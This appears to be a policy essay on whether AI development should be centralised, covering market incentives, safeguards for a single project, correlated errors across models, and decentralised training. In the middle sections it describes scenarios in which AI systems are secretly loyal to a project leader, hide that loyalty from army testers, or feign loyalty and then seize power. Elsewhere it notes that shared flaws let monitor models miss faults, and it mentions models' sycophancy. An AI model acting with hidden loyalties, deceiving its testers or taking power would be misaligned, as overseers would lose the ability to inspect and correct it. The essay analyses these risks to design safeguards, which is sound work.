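When one project is in charge, customers can't switch to a better-aligned AI, so the project has less incentive to align its own. Suppose an AI assistant saves a hospital $10 million a year but makes errors that cost it $3 million. If a rival offers the same saving with only $1 million of errors, the hospital gains $2 million a year by switching, and the first developer has to improve or lose the contract. If there is no rival, the hospital's only alternative is to do without an assistant, so it will keep the one it has as long as the errors cost less than $10 million a year. The cost of the errors could more than triple without the project losing the contract.

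The hospital could still complain, and a government project might listen to voters for much the same reason a company listens to customers. But complaints are more persuasive when people can compare the product with another. If every AI assistant in the country sometimes makes up test results, doctors may conclude that all AI does this.

Inspectors would have the same difficulty, because the staff of a single AI project would probably understand its models far better than any outsider. Anyone who wanted to check the models would need those staff to explain the methods or supply the tools. With several laboratories, an inspector can at least hire someone who trained at a different one. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, a Foresight Institute essay in favour of considering decentralised futures, argues that one organisation is likely to spend less on searching for faults than a whole industry does,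 and so may be easier for a deceptive AI system to fool.

A project can replace some of these outside pressures with internal rules. It could promise to publish its test results, let many companies sell access to its models, or stay out of political lobbying. Hadshar and Davidson object that such rules are "a matter of policy, not competitive survival", so the project or the government could abandon them later. A monopoly may lose nothing by doing so, whereas a company with competitors can go bankrupt if it stops listening to its customers.

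The United States has already adopted and quickly dropped one such rule. In 2023 President Biden ordered companies to tell the government about training runs that used more than 10²⁶ computing operations and to share the results of safety tests, but the order was revoked in January 2025.

Companies that face competition can also abandon promises, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause. A single project could not use domestic rivals as an excuse for breaking a promise, but it would also have no rivals who could attract customers and staff by keeping that promise.

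A single project would have so much power that it would attract ambitious people, and *Multipolar AI is Underrated* suggests that the competition to lead it would favour the ruthless. An incompetent leader could be just as harmful. If the government appointed someone who did not take the dangers of AI seriously, the United States would have no other, more careful laboratory to fall back on.

A single project would still have one strong incentive to align AI, because its leaders would want systems that followed their instructions and would not want to die in a catastrophe. Without a domestic race, they might also have more time to learn how to control their systems. Centralisation could therefore strengthen the incentive to make AI obey its controllers while weakening the incentive to make it serve everyone else.

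### Systems that are loyal to the wrong people

A system that carries out one leader's orders against the wishes of the public is not aligned, even if it behaves exactly as its engineers intended.

Somebody has to choose whose wishes an AI follows, and Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers how a project would do this if it had solved the technical problem of alignment. The project would write rules for its AI. The obvious arrangement would be to let the project's governing board settle unclear cases and change the rules, which would give the board the final say over everything the AI did. If a private company built the system, control could end up with its chief executive or its largest shareholders.

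Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes what could happen if such people wanted to seize a country. A leader who had replaced soldiers, officials and workers with AI would face nobody able to refuse an order or go on strike. Forethought identifies three conditions that would make this kind of coup more likely:

- **Open loyalty.** Institutions use AI systems that put one leader's orders first. For example, the makers of a military robot might train it to follow both the law and the head of state, without specifying which comes first when they conflict.
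- **Hidden loyalty.** The systems appear to serve an institution while secretly working for somebody else.
- **Exclusive access.** A few people have the use of AI that is far better than anyone else's at hacking, designing weapons or planning a political campaign.

These conditions reinforce one another. In one of Forethought's scenarios, the American government merges frontier development into a single project in 2030. The project's director replaces its researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. On his orders, each generation of systems makes the next secretly loyal to him as well. The army tests the systems but finds nothing, because nobody outside the project has AI good enough to detect the loyalty. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, the director orders the army's robots to surround the White House.

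This could also happen in a country with several AI companies, but it would be harder. Rival laboratories would have the expertise to search one another's systems for hidden loyalties, and an army that bought from several suppliers could use one supplier's AI to monitor another's. If all the army's systems came from one project, a hidden loyalty or a security flaw could affect every one of them, which would make the project a single point of failure for the whole state.

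The scenario requires AI much more capable than the systems of 2025, and governments that give it control of weapons. Researchers have built demonstration models that hide a goal until they can act on it, but Forethought judged that models at the time could be trained to deceive only in basic ways that were easy to discover. How dangerous hidden loyalty becomes will depend on whether detection improves as fast as concealment. This is another reason to want skilled people outside the project, since people inside it may be the ones doing the concealing.

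A coup could also go wrong for the person who staged it, because an AI that only pretended to be loyal might help them take power and then take it for itself. Anyone planning a coup would have to trust AI systems with weapons and remove the people who might have restrained those systems, which would make it easier for a misaligned system to take over.

### Safeguards for a central project

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the United States should have a single project, but sets out how to make one safer. In her design, a board of technical experts could approve or reject the training of new models. Congress would give the board its authority by law, which should make it harder to abolish than a committee created by a president or director. At set checkpoints, the project would have to show that it was safe to continue, instead of continuing until somebody proved that it was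 dangerous. Both the leaders and the technical staff could call an emergency pause.

Other parts of the design deal with bad news. The team that estimates the probability of a catastrophe would be separate from the people responsible for reducing it, who might judge their own work too kindly. Engineers could report concerns through a representative who kept their names secret, and the project would have to resolve those concerns as well as record them. For urgent warnings, Hastings-Woodhouse cites the precedent of CRITIC, a system that American intelligence agencies introduced in 1959. In its first year, it cut the time that critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

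These measures would work well if the leaders wanted to avoid an accident but lacked information. They would work less well if the leaders themselves were the danger, because even quick warnings would go to the people causing the problem.

Forethought's coup report focuses on this second problem. It proposes splitting the development of each model between teams, so that nobody could alter the whole process unnoticed. Several people would have to approve access to any model without safety restrictions. The project would also take a digital fingerprint of each finished model and store copies in several places, so that others could check the model for tampering. Legislators from all major parties, courts and outside auditors would have enough access to see what the AI could do and how the leaders were using it.

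Forethought admits that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards on the way to seizing power. The sturdiest safeguards are those a leader can't remove without someone else's cooperation, such as a lock that requires a second person's key. An advisory committee is weaker because a director can ignore its advice. Even a safeguard the leader can remove may help if its removal is conspicuous enough to warn people.

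Hadshar and Davidson also suggest limiting a central project by giving it less to do. It could carry out only the initial training and safety tests, then share models close to the frontier with many private companies, which would adapt them and sell access. A hospital that disliked one company's assistant could then switch to another's. This would restore much of the competition among businesses that deploy AI, where competition does the most for safety, according to Tsoy's model. But every company would inherit any fault that the project had trained into the original model, so customers could not escape it by switching.

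They also describe the reverse arrangement, in which several companies keep developing frontier models but need a central body's approval to train a significantly more capable one. The companies would keep their customers and their interest in finding one another's faults, and the central body would control only the pace of development.

### The case that Forethought underrates loss of control

Critics of the 2024 analysis argue that Hadshar and Davidson reached their conclusion because they thought an AI takeover was fairly unlikely. Hadshar and Davidson put the chance that misaligned AI causes a catastrophe at under 10%, and said they had not modelled how to weigh this risk against the danger of concentrated power.

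The case for a single project depends heavily on how likely an AI takeover is. Suppose that a takeover and a permanent dictatorship would be equally bad, and that a single project would prevent a quarter of takeovers but add 4 percentage points to the risk of dictatorship. If the risk of takeover is 8%, the project removes 2 points of risk and adds 4, so it does more harm than good. If the risk of takeover is 40%, it removes 10 points and adds 4, and the case for centralising is strong. Someone who expects AI to escape human control may also think it hardly matters which people were in charge beforehand.

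Another argument for a single project is that every independent attempt to build AGI is another chance to build a misaligned one. If each project has a 5% chance of making a catastrophic mistake, five independent projects carry a combined risk of about 23%. This assumes that one misaligned system is enough for a catastrophe, even if the other four are aligned and try to contain it. It also assumes that a project is equally careful whether or not it has rivals. A race could push each project's risk above 5%, which would strengthen the argument, but the risk from a monopoly that nobody could inspect might also exceed 5%.

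Critics also doubt that several companies could protect their weights as well as one project could, because an attacker needs to break into only one company and can choose the least secure. Hadshar and Davidson reply that the government could protect all the companies or set strict standards for them, but they acknowledge that they are not security experts and could be wrong.

A more technical objection is that the analysis compares projects at different levels of capability. A project that had pooled everybody's chips might have much more powerful models in 2028 than any of five separate companies, so the theft of its weights would do more damage. But that difference comes partly from faster progress. It would be fairer to compare the two arrangements at the same capability, which the single project might reach in 2028 and the companies in 2030. The companies would then have had two more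 years to work on safety and security.

This correction counts against a single project if pooling resources speeds up AI, and in its favour if bureaucracy slows AI down. Some critics expect a large slowdown and see it as the main benefit of centralising. They can't also rely on the larger lead over China that pooling is supposed to produce, unless China slows down even more.

### A consortium with an end date

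By 2026 Forethought had become more interested in a central project, provided no single country controlled it. MacAskill tentatively considers an international project the best feasible way to govern the arrival of superintelligence. According to *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, Forethought mainly intended the international project as a safer alternative to a US-only one, not necessarily as the ideal. MacAskill still worries that it would concentrate power more than well-regulated private companies would.

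His plan has nine founding members: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea. The last four are important to the supply of advanced chips. The founders would hold most of the equity, and countries would vote in proportion to their shares:

| Holder | Share of equity |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The eight other founders together | 15% |
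| Non-members that agree not to train frontier models | 10% |
| Later members and investors, including companies that cannot vote | 23% |

The United States could decide ordinary questions alone. Major decisions would require two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of at least six of the nine founders, so the United States alone or any four founders together could block them. These decisions include when to deploy a model, whether to release its weights and, most importantly for alignment, what goals and rules it should follow.

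A project shared by several countries would restore some of the outside scrutiny that a national project lacks. Japan, for example, would not want the shared AI to be secretly loyal to an American president, so it would have a reason to pay its own experts to check. The members would be rivals, much like companies in a market, although a dissatisfied member could not switch to a different frontier model.

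The United States could take over the project after it succeeded, since half of the data centres would be on American soil. MacAskill therefore proposes giving every founder access to switches that could shut the data centres down. If technically feasible, the project would also encrypt the model weights and divide them among the founders, so that nobody could decrypt them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. These measures depend less on goodwill than a voting rule does. But engineers would have to make them work on hardware that the American government could physically reach, and a founder might hesitate to use a switch against an ally it depended on for defence.

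The arrangement would also be temporary. Members would have to negotiate a permanent one within five years of the arrival of AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner. Forethought argues that people will be better at designing such an institution once they have had time to think about it and can use advanced AI. A deadline might also reassure countries that dislike the initial terms. However, if the project became powerful enough to act as a world government, it could ignore the deadline along with its other rules.

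Countries left outside the consortium would have reason to fear it. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* warns that rival powers might attack first if they believed one project was about to dominate the world. MacAskill's plan tries to reduce this danger by rewarding countries that cooperate. Those that agreed not to train frontier models would receive a share of the equity, cheap access to the AI and a promise that the consortium would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. China could join later but would not be a founder, because MacAskill assumes that the United States would not accept it as one.

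Forethought defends restricting the project to democracies partly by arguing that a project open to every country might be more likely to become authoritarian. It cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought that rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern their country. In the countries most likely to take part in the project, the figure was 31%. This is a reason to prefer those countries as founders, but it doesn't guarantee that their project would not become authoritarian.

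### What developers said in 2026 about control by a few

The heads of AI companies have raised similar worries. In an August 2026 interview, Sam Altman of OpenAI said he feared that a handful of companies or people would control AI and leave everybody else without a say (Wheatley, 2026, *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered*). He also worried that AI might escape human control, but thought that people frightened of this could make the concentration of power more likely by giving up too much liberty for safety.

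Wheatley took this as a veiled reference to Amodei, who has called for stronger government regulation. But Amodei's plan to slow the industry down would centralise control much less than a single project would, because the companies would stay separate, with their own customers and staff. Altman endorsed the call for a slowdown the following month. He also runs OpenAI, which might end up with the control he described and which keeps the weights of its most powerful models private. His warning is more convincing as a description of the danger than as evidence that OpenAI would give up power to avoid it.

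Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, was more worried about control by AI itself. In November he wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, and that the industry should build technology that gives all humans more agency, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. A central project that kept its systems obedient to a small board could prevent that handover but still leave almost everyone with less agency.

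## Do more developers mean more safeguards or more ways to fail?

Having ten AI developers instead of one creates ten places where something can go badly wrong, but if one developer fails, the other nine may still have systems that work. Whether the extra nine make people safer depends on how individual failures combine into harm.

Suppose a bank uses AI systems from three developers to check every large payment, and holds the payment if any system flags it as possible fraud. A fraud gets through only if all three systems miss it, so adding a fourth would make the bank safer. Now suppose three developers each hold a model that could help somebody make a biological weapon. A thief needs to steal only one of the models, so adding a fourth developer with such a model would make a theft more likely.

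### Three developers and a shared flaw

If three developers each fail independently with probability 0.1, all three fail with probability 0.1³ = 0.001, and at least one fails with probability 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271. Compared with a single developer, three therefore make harm a hundred times less likely if it requires all of them to fail, but about 2.7 times as likely if one failure is enough.

Now suppose there is a probability of 0.5 that the outcome depends entirely on something the developers have in common, such as a training method. In that case they either all fail, with probability 0.1, or all succeed. Otherwise they fail independently, as before. Each developer still fails with probability 0.1, but the combined figures change:

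- All three fail: 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.001 = 0.0505
- At least one fails: 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.271 = 0.1855

The shared flaw makes it fifty times as likely that all three developers fail, but about a third less likely that at least one does. The average number of failures is 0.3 with or without the flaw, but the flaw makes failures more likely to happen together.

Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which parts that look separate fail at the same time because they share a flaw or a supplier. Adding more developers gives little protection against it:

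| Developers | All fail: independent | All fail: shared flaw possible | At least one fails: independent | At least one fails: shared flaw possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.05% | 27.1% | 18.55% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 5.0% | 65.1% | 37.6% |

With a shared flaw possible, the chance that all fail never drops below 5%, however many developers there are.

### Who does the safety work

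This arithmetic treats each developer's chance of failing as fixed. In practice, developers choose how much to spend on safety, and some may free-ride on others' efforts. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, showed that the temptation to free-ride depends on how separate efforts combine. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applied this idea to computer systems, using the defence of a city as an illustration. Under total effort, the strength of the city wall depends on the sum of everyone's work, while in the weakest-link case it depends on the wall's lowest point. In the best-shot case, the city has several walls and only the highest one matters.

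AI safety includes problems of all three kinds. Progress in published safety research depends roughly on total effort, because each finding adds to the others. If several developers have a dangerous capability, keeping it from criminals is a weakest-link problem. Inventing a reliable test for hidden loyalties is a best-shot problem, because everyone can use the best test once somebody publishes it.

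Suppose that three developers would lose equally from a failure, and that each unit of effort cuts the remaining risk by the same proportion. Each developer stops working on safety once the risk reaches a level at which further effort costs more than it saves that developer. Let these levels be 1%, 5% and 10%, with the highest belonging to the developer that finds safety work most expensive. Varian's formulas then give the following results:

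| How efforts combine | Risk if each developer suits itself | Risk that would be best for the three together |
|---|---|---|
| Total effort or best shot | 1% | 0.33% |
| Weakest link | 10% | 5.3% |

Under total effort or best shot, the developer with the 1% level does all the work and the other two free-ride. It stops too early because it ignores what the others would gain from further work. Under weakest link, nobody can free-ride, but the two more careful developers also stop at 10% because further work by them would be wasted.

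Hirshleifer found that people come closer to the ideal effort in weakest-link cases than in total-effort cases, and fall further short of it in best-shot cases. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) confirmed this pattern of free-riding experimentally in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*. This is compatible with the high risk in the second row of the table, where the developers come closer to their joint ideal, but the ideal itself is less safe because every developer has to make the effort.

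Adding a developer can lower the risk in the total-effort row and raise it in the weakest-link row. A fourth developer with a level of 0.5% would halve the total-effort risk and leave the weakest-link risk unchanged. One with a level of 20% would double the weakest-link risk and leave the total-effort risk unchanged. Varian concludes more generally that adding people with varied costs makes total-effort systems more reliable and weakest-link systems less reliable.

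Varian also proposes different legal remedies for the two cases. When safety depends on total effort, he would make the party that can prevent a failure at the lowest cost liable for everyone else's losses. When it depends on the weakest link, he finds that strict liability is generally not enough and courts need to set a standard of care and hold liable anyone who falls below it. For AI, this supports a common minimum standard for guarding dangerous models, but gives no reason to make every developer do the same safety research.

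Who commits first also matters. In the weakest-link case, a developer that visibly commits to a high standard can expect the others to match it, up to the level that the least motivated will accept. In the total-effort case, an early mover can commit to doing very little and leave the work to others. Neither result accounts for the race between developers, in which even a matching commitment could put a developer at a disadvantage.

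### When extra guards make things worse

Free-riding can also weaken a system of backups. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that adding guards to American nuclear sites could make them less secure. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, lists Sagan's three reasons: an error common to all the guards, guards who shirk because others are on duty, and overcompensation, in which people take more risks because they feel protected. Ghaffarzadegan's simulations supported two of the three. Cheng (2005), in *Redundancy and Reliability*, similarly found from economic theory that free-riding can make a system with more backups less reliable.

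Suppose one team of testers would catch 90% of the dangerous faults in an AI model. Two equally careful and independent teams would together miss only 1%. But if each team relaxes because the other is there, and catches only 65%, together they miss 0.35², or about 12%, which is more than the 10% that one careful team would miss. An AI company that admits several outside evaluators could have this problem if each assumes that another has examined the riskiest system. Making each team responsible for particular faults would reduce the temptation to relax, but it would also remove some of the overlap that makes two teams useful.

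### The most optimistic developer decides

Even developers who are all careful and well-meaning can do harm if any one of them can act alone. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this the unilateralist's curse. If several people separately judge whether to do something that affects everyone, and any one of them can do it, the decision falls to whoever views it most favourably. If the action is a bad idea, that person has misjudged it the most.

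Suppose publishing a model would do net harm, with a true value of −1. Each developer estimates the value with an independent, normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 1, and publishes if its estimate is above zero. A single developer would publish by mistake 16% of the time. With five equally careful developers, the chance that at least one publishes is 58%, and with ten it is 82%.

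The developers could correct for this by demanding stronger evidence before acting alone. If each of the five published only when its estimate was above +1, the chance of a mistaken publication would fall to 11%, although they would also hold back some models worth publishing. If they voted and followed the majority, the chance would fall to 3%. Bostrom and his co-authors favour this kind of deference to the group, which can work without a central authority if every developer accepts being overruled.

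The curse also applies to vetoes. If any one of five developers or governments can veto a safety measure, the one most pessimistic about it decides the outcome, and the group blocks too many useful measures.

These figures assume that the developers' errors are independent. If all five made exactly the same error, the chance of a mistaken publication would be 16% whether they acted alone or voted. Shared errors therefore weaken the curse, but they also remove the benefit of a second opinion.

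### How independent are AI models?

Researchers have mostly studied independence by checking whether models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. On another set of 12,032 questions, most with ten options, pairs drawn from 349 models agreed in 42% of such cases, compared with about 13% by chance.

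Agreement on wrong answers reduces the value of a panel. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven companies 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was whatever most of 100 human annotators had chosen. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

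k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

where k is the number of models and φ the average correlation. Nine models were worth about two independent ones, and at that correlation even an unlimited number would be worth only 2.6. The panel's majority was right 72% of the time, compared with a predicted 94% for independent judges. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, when independence would have predicted fewer than one. Panels of human annotators were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes across three datasets, although Kohli estimated this by drawing ten labels at a time from the pooled human answers.

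Many of these sentence pairs are ambiguous, so some of the "errors" are reasonable minority readings. But shared mistakes also appear on questions with firmer answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), three models forecast the answers to 568 questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

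Correlations between pairs of models can still understate how often all of them fail together. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on the same 17 problems, or 5.2%, while a standard statistical model based on the pairwise correlations predicted 2.1%. Chen explains the gap with a statistical model similar to the three-developer example, in which all the AI models fail on certain problems and err independently on the rest. As in that example, adding more models does not remove the joint failures.

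Question format made a large difference to whether all the models failed on the same question. Each of 130 multiple-choice science questions was answered correctly by at least one of the 52 models. When Chen removed the options from 79 such questions, all the models failed on 10. A model sometimes guesses correctly among four options, but real tasks rarely come with options.

When every model fails at a problem, the problem may be too hard for current AI, or the developers may share a flaw. Better models would solve the problems that are too hard today, but they might keep the shared flaw. In either case, a user who relied on a rival model as a backup would get no help.

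The results also vary between tasks. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.12 between the errors of Claude and Gemini, the two best performers on its 62 questions, while eight weaker models had an average correlation of 0.90 with one another. In Kohli's study, however, versions of Claude and Gemini were the most closely correlated pair, at 0.60. A buyer therefore can't assume that two models that make different errors on one task will do so on another.

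Similarity in open-ended answers is harder to measure. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported that models from different companies give much the same answers to creative requests. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) attributes much of this measured similarity to the topic and language that any two answers to the same request share, and to their usually similar length. One model may describe time as a river and another as a thief, and a computer will still rate the two metaphors as fairly similar. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) compared 18 models on 279 questions and found that their answers tended to share meanings but differ in wording, so the models probably do converge to some extent.

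### From shared mistakes to shared misalignment

Almost all of these studies measure wrong answers, and two models that miss the same mathematics problem don't necessarily pursue the same wrong goals. There is less evidence about shared faults in alignment, but sycophancy is one example. Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested eleven models from a market with several competing companies and found that, on average, the models endorsed users' actions far more often than people did. Customers who dislike a fault gain little from being able to switch if every rival's model has it too.

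Shared errors also weaken plans to use one company's AI to check another's. Kim and colleagues had some models grade others and found that each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked wrong answers as correct when it would have made the same mistake. A monitor would likewise miss faults that it shares with the system it watches.

The same problem can affect people outside the AI industry when many decision-makers rely on the same or very similar algorithms, which is called algorithmic monoculture. Kim and colleagues simulated up to 20 employers with the same job description, each using a randomly chosen language model to pick the top quarter of applicants for interview. With 20 employers, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with about 0.3% if the employers had chosen at random. Some of the 20% were presumably poor candidates whom any employer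 would reject, so the comparison overstates the harm, but a good candidate whom the models misjudge would also have few places left to apply. Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg, who co-wrote the study, had argued in earlier work that monoculture can still help applicants on average, because those who get offers have more to choose from.

### Why models resemble one another

Developers train their models on overlapping text and use similar designs, which *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) gives as one reason for correlated errors. In the larger of Kim and colleagues' comparisons, sharing a basic design raised two models' agreement on wrong answers by 7.6 percentage points, and coming from the same company raised it by 6.6. A developer may also train its model on the outputs of a rival's model (distillation), which can copy the rival's mistakes along with its skills. Shared suppliers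 also link developers, for example when two companies use the same contractor for their safety tests.

Outsiders can't always see these links. Kim and colleagues found that when a Google model and one from the company Writer were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time. The researchers knew of no public statement connecting the two.

Whether two models come from the same company is generally a poor guide to whether their errors are independent. In Kohli's study, two models from the same company had only slightly more similar errors than two from different companies. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found no clear difference between the two kinds of pair when 15 small models estimated quantities.

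Competition may make models more alike, since every developer wants its models to give the right answers to the same questions. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) sorted 130 models into five bands of ability, compared each with models from other developers in the same band, and found that mistakes were more similar in the higher bands. Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes. If this continues, frontier developers will be worse backups for one another than we would expect from their number. However, the low correlation between Claude and Gemini on one test shows that similarity isn't inevitable.

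### The price of independence

Kohli calculates that halving the correlation between the nine judges, from 0.39 to 0.20, would make them worth 3.5 independent votes instead of 2.2 and close about half the gap in accuracy. To lower the correlation, developers could use different training data and designs, build monitors separately from the models they monitor, or add human reviewers, whose mistakes seem to be less alike.

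Each of these has drawbacks. Using separate data and designs means paying several times for similar work, and an unusual design may perform worse. Human reviewers are slow and expensive. A panel of different models is also of little use if some are much weaker than others. When Chen tested every possible trio from a pool of 15 models of varying quality, the majority vote on hard questions scored on average 10 percentage points below the trio's best member. Among models of similar quality, a varied trio beat three attempts by the best model, but by only 2.7 points.

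A less obvious drawback is that developers may have to stop sharing good ideas. Suppose the three developers from the earlier example, who fail independently with probability 0.1, all adopt the same safety method. The method halves each developer's chance of failing to 0.05, but creates a 50% chance that their outcomes are linked, so that either all three fail or none does.

| | Separate methods | One better method |
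|---|---|---|
| All three fail | 0.1% | 2.5% |
| At least one fails | 27.1% | 9.6% |

If one misaligned system could cause a catastrophe, which is the case most people who fear a rogue superintelligence have in mind, developers should all use the same, more reliable method. Those who hope that rival AI systems will keep one another in check are relying on the world surviving as long as one developer has a sound system. In that case, developers would do better to keep their separate methods, even though each would be more likely to fail.

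A single project could get some of this variety by paying several teams to train different models and having each model examine the others. It would also save money by not repeating ideas that had already failed. But the same leaders would decide which differences to fund, so a mistake in their judgement could affect every team. A separate developer can pursue an idea that those leaders would have rejected, for as long as somebody else will fund it.

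## Do open weights, distributed training and token voting spread control?

Very few groups can afford to train a frontier model, so advocates of decentralised AI look for other ways to spread control. Companies can publish the weights of their models, people can pool their computers to train new ones, and holders of a digital token can vote on a project or earn a share of its rewards.

### Models that anyone can download

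People who use an open-weight model don't need the developer's permission to keep it, study it or change it. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, users who preferred it could only protest. If OpenAI had published the weights, those users could have kept running the model themselves or paid a hosting company to run it for them.

Outsiders can also test what a developer says about its model. In 2025 the start-up Prime Intellect made INTELLECT-2 by further training QwQ-32B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, with the help of more than 800 machines, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, cite independent tests in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than QwQ-32B.

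This kind of scrutiny helps people notice a model's faults and makes it easy for them to leave. But a developer that gives its model away loses little when users leave. In the earlier example of the dishonest assistant, 50,000 departing subscribers cost the company $1 million a month. If they had downloaded the assistant for free, the company would have lost only some reputation and perhaps some sales of related services.

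It is also unclear who will keep paying to build open models. Fair Observer's *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026), an opinion article in favour of decentralised AI, repeats an estimate that about 80% of American AI start-ups build on Chinese open models. It adds that such models are very expensive to build but cost almost nothing to copy, and that Alibaba had recently kept three releases in a row closed. Users can keep the open weights they already have, but they depend on companies' willingness to release new ones.

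Anyone who can change a model can also change its safeguards, such as DeepSeek V4-Pro's refusals, which were already easy to get round. A developer cannot recall weights it has published. OpenAI reversed the sycophantic update to GPT-4o within days because the model ran on computers it controlled. If it had published that version's weights, a correction would have reached only the people who chose to install it. Careful developers therefore have a strong reason to test before publishing, but those that expect their mistakes to harm other people have less.

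Kryś and her co-authors point out that publishing a model is not enough to get it running on a large scale. Somebody who wanted to run a million fraudulent conversations at once would need specialised chips, which are mostly in data centres whose owners can refuse service. This gives some protection against mass misuse, but much less against an attacker who needs only one copy for a single target.

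### Training one model on many people's machines

Open weights spread access to a model that one organisation has already made. Training over the internet is supposed to spread control over how a model is made as well, but some versions spread only the machines. OpenAI, for example, trained GPT-4.5 in several data centres but still ran the whole process itself. Kryś and colleagues call this distributed training, and reserve the term decentralised training for runs in which many owners contribute machines and no central body coordinates them.

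Distributed training is difficult because the chips have to communicate so often. Training changes a model's parameters in a long series of small steps, and chips in a data centre normally share their results after every step, over very fast cables. Epoch AI calculates that training a model with 671 billion parameters would take about 5,000 years if the chips shared results after every step over a home connection that uploads 60 megabits a second.

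A method called DiLoCo, published in 2023, gets round the problem by letting machines work alone for long periods:

1. Every participant starts with the same copy of the model.
2. Each trains its copy on its own share of the text for many steps, without contacting the others.
3. Each participant works out how far every parameter has moved, and sends these changes to the rest.
4. All of them apply the average change, which makes their copies identical again, and return to the second step.

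If a parameter starts at 5.0 and three participants move it to 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8, the average change is −0.3 and everyone continues from 4.7. In the DiLoCo experiments, participants could take up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss in quality, but the loss grows with the number of participants. Epoch AI estimates, by rough extrapolation, that a run with 10,000 participants would need six times as much computation as a centralised run to produce an equally good model.

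Participants can also send less at each exchange. In the training run described in *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026), participants divided the parameters into blocks of 4,096 and sent only the 64 largest changes from each block. Each change took 14 bits, 12 for its position in the block and 2 for its rounded value. Sending all 4,096 changes at full precision (32 bits each) would have taken about 146 times as much data. Participants stored whatever they left out and added most of it to their next message, so small changes were mostly delayed rather than lost.

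Their run was much larger than the one that Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report*, had described a little over a year earlier:

| | INTELLECT-1 (2024) | Covenant-72B (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 10 billion | 72 billion |
| Training text, in tokens (word fragments) | 1 trillion | 1.1 trillion |
| Participants | Up to 14 groups of chips at a time, from 30 providers | About 17 contributors per round, at least 70 in all |
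| Who could join | Approved providers | Anyone with suitable hardware |
| Work between exchanges | About 38 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Time per exchange | 1 to 7 minutes | About 70 seconds |
| Computing operations | 6 × 10²² | About 5 × 10²³ |

The last row estimates training compute with a common rule of thumb, six operations per parameter per token. By that measure, Covenant-72B used about eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1. But Epoch AI estimated that the frontier models of 2025, such as xAI's Grok 4, used about a thousand times as much as runs of this size, and the frontier has advanced since. In the team's own tests, Covenant-72B performed about as well as LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta released in 2023. It scored slightly higher on a broad test of knowledge (67.1% against 65.6%) and lower on several tests of common sense.

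Sources disagree about whether distributed training runs will catch up with the frontier. Epoch AI found that the scale of these runs had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with recent growth of about fivefold a year at the frontier. If both trends continued, the two would meet after five and a half years. Fair Observer cites the difference in growth rates and concludes that the only question is when distributed runs will catch up. Although Epoch AI thinks communication limits would probably not prevent a frontier-scale distributed run, it thinks volunteers and small companies are unlikely to gather enough chips for one this decade.

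### Who was in charge of Covenant-72B?

The contributors to Covenant-72B decided very little about the model. Anyone could join, but each was expected to bring at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, which rules out almost everybody. A validator program scored the contributions and chose which ones to use, and the participants exchanged files through storage run by one American company, Cloudflare. Covenant AI and its academic partners had already chosen the design and the training text. Separately from the network, they also turned the model into a chatbot, the last stage of training and the one in which a developer does most to shape how a model treats people.

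Pluralis, another company in the field, lowers the hardware barrier by splitting the model so that no machine has to hold all of it. According to Fair Observer, it trained an 8-billion-parameter model in June 2026 on thousands of processors, including some from gaming computers. Many more people can take part in a run like this, but they still have to supply a machine.

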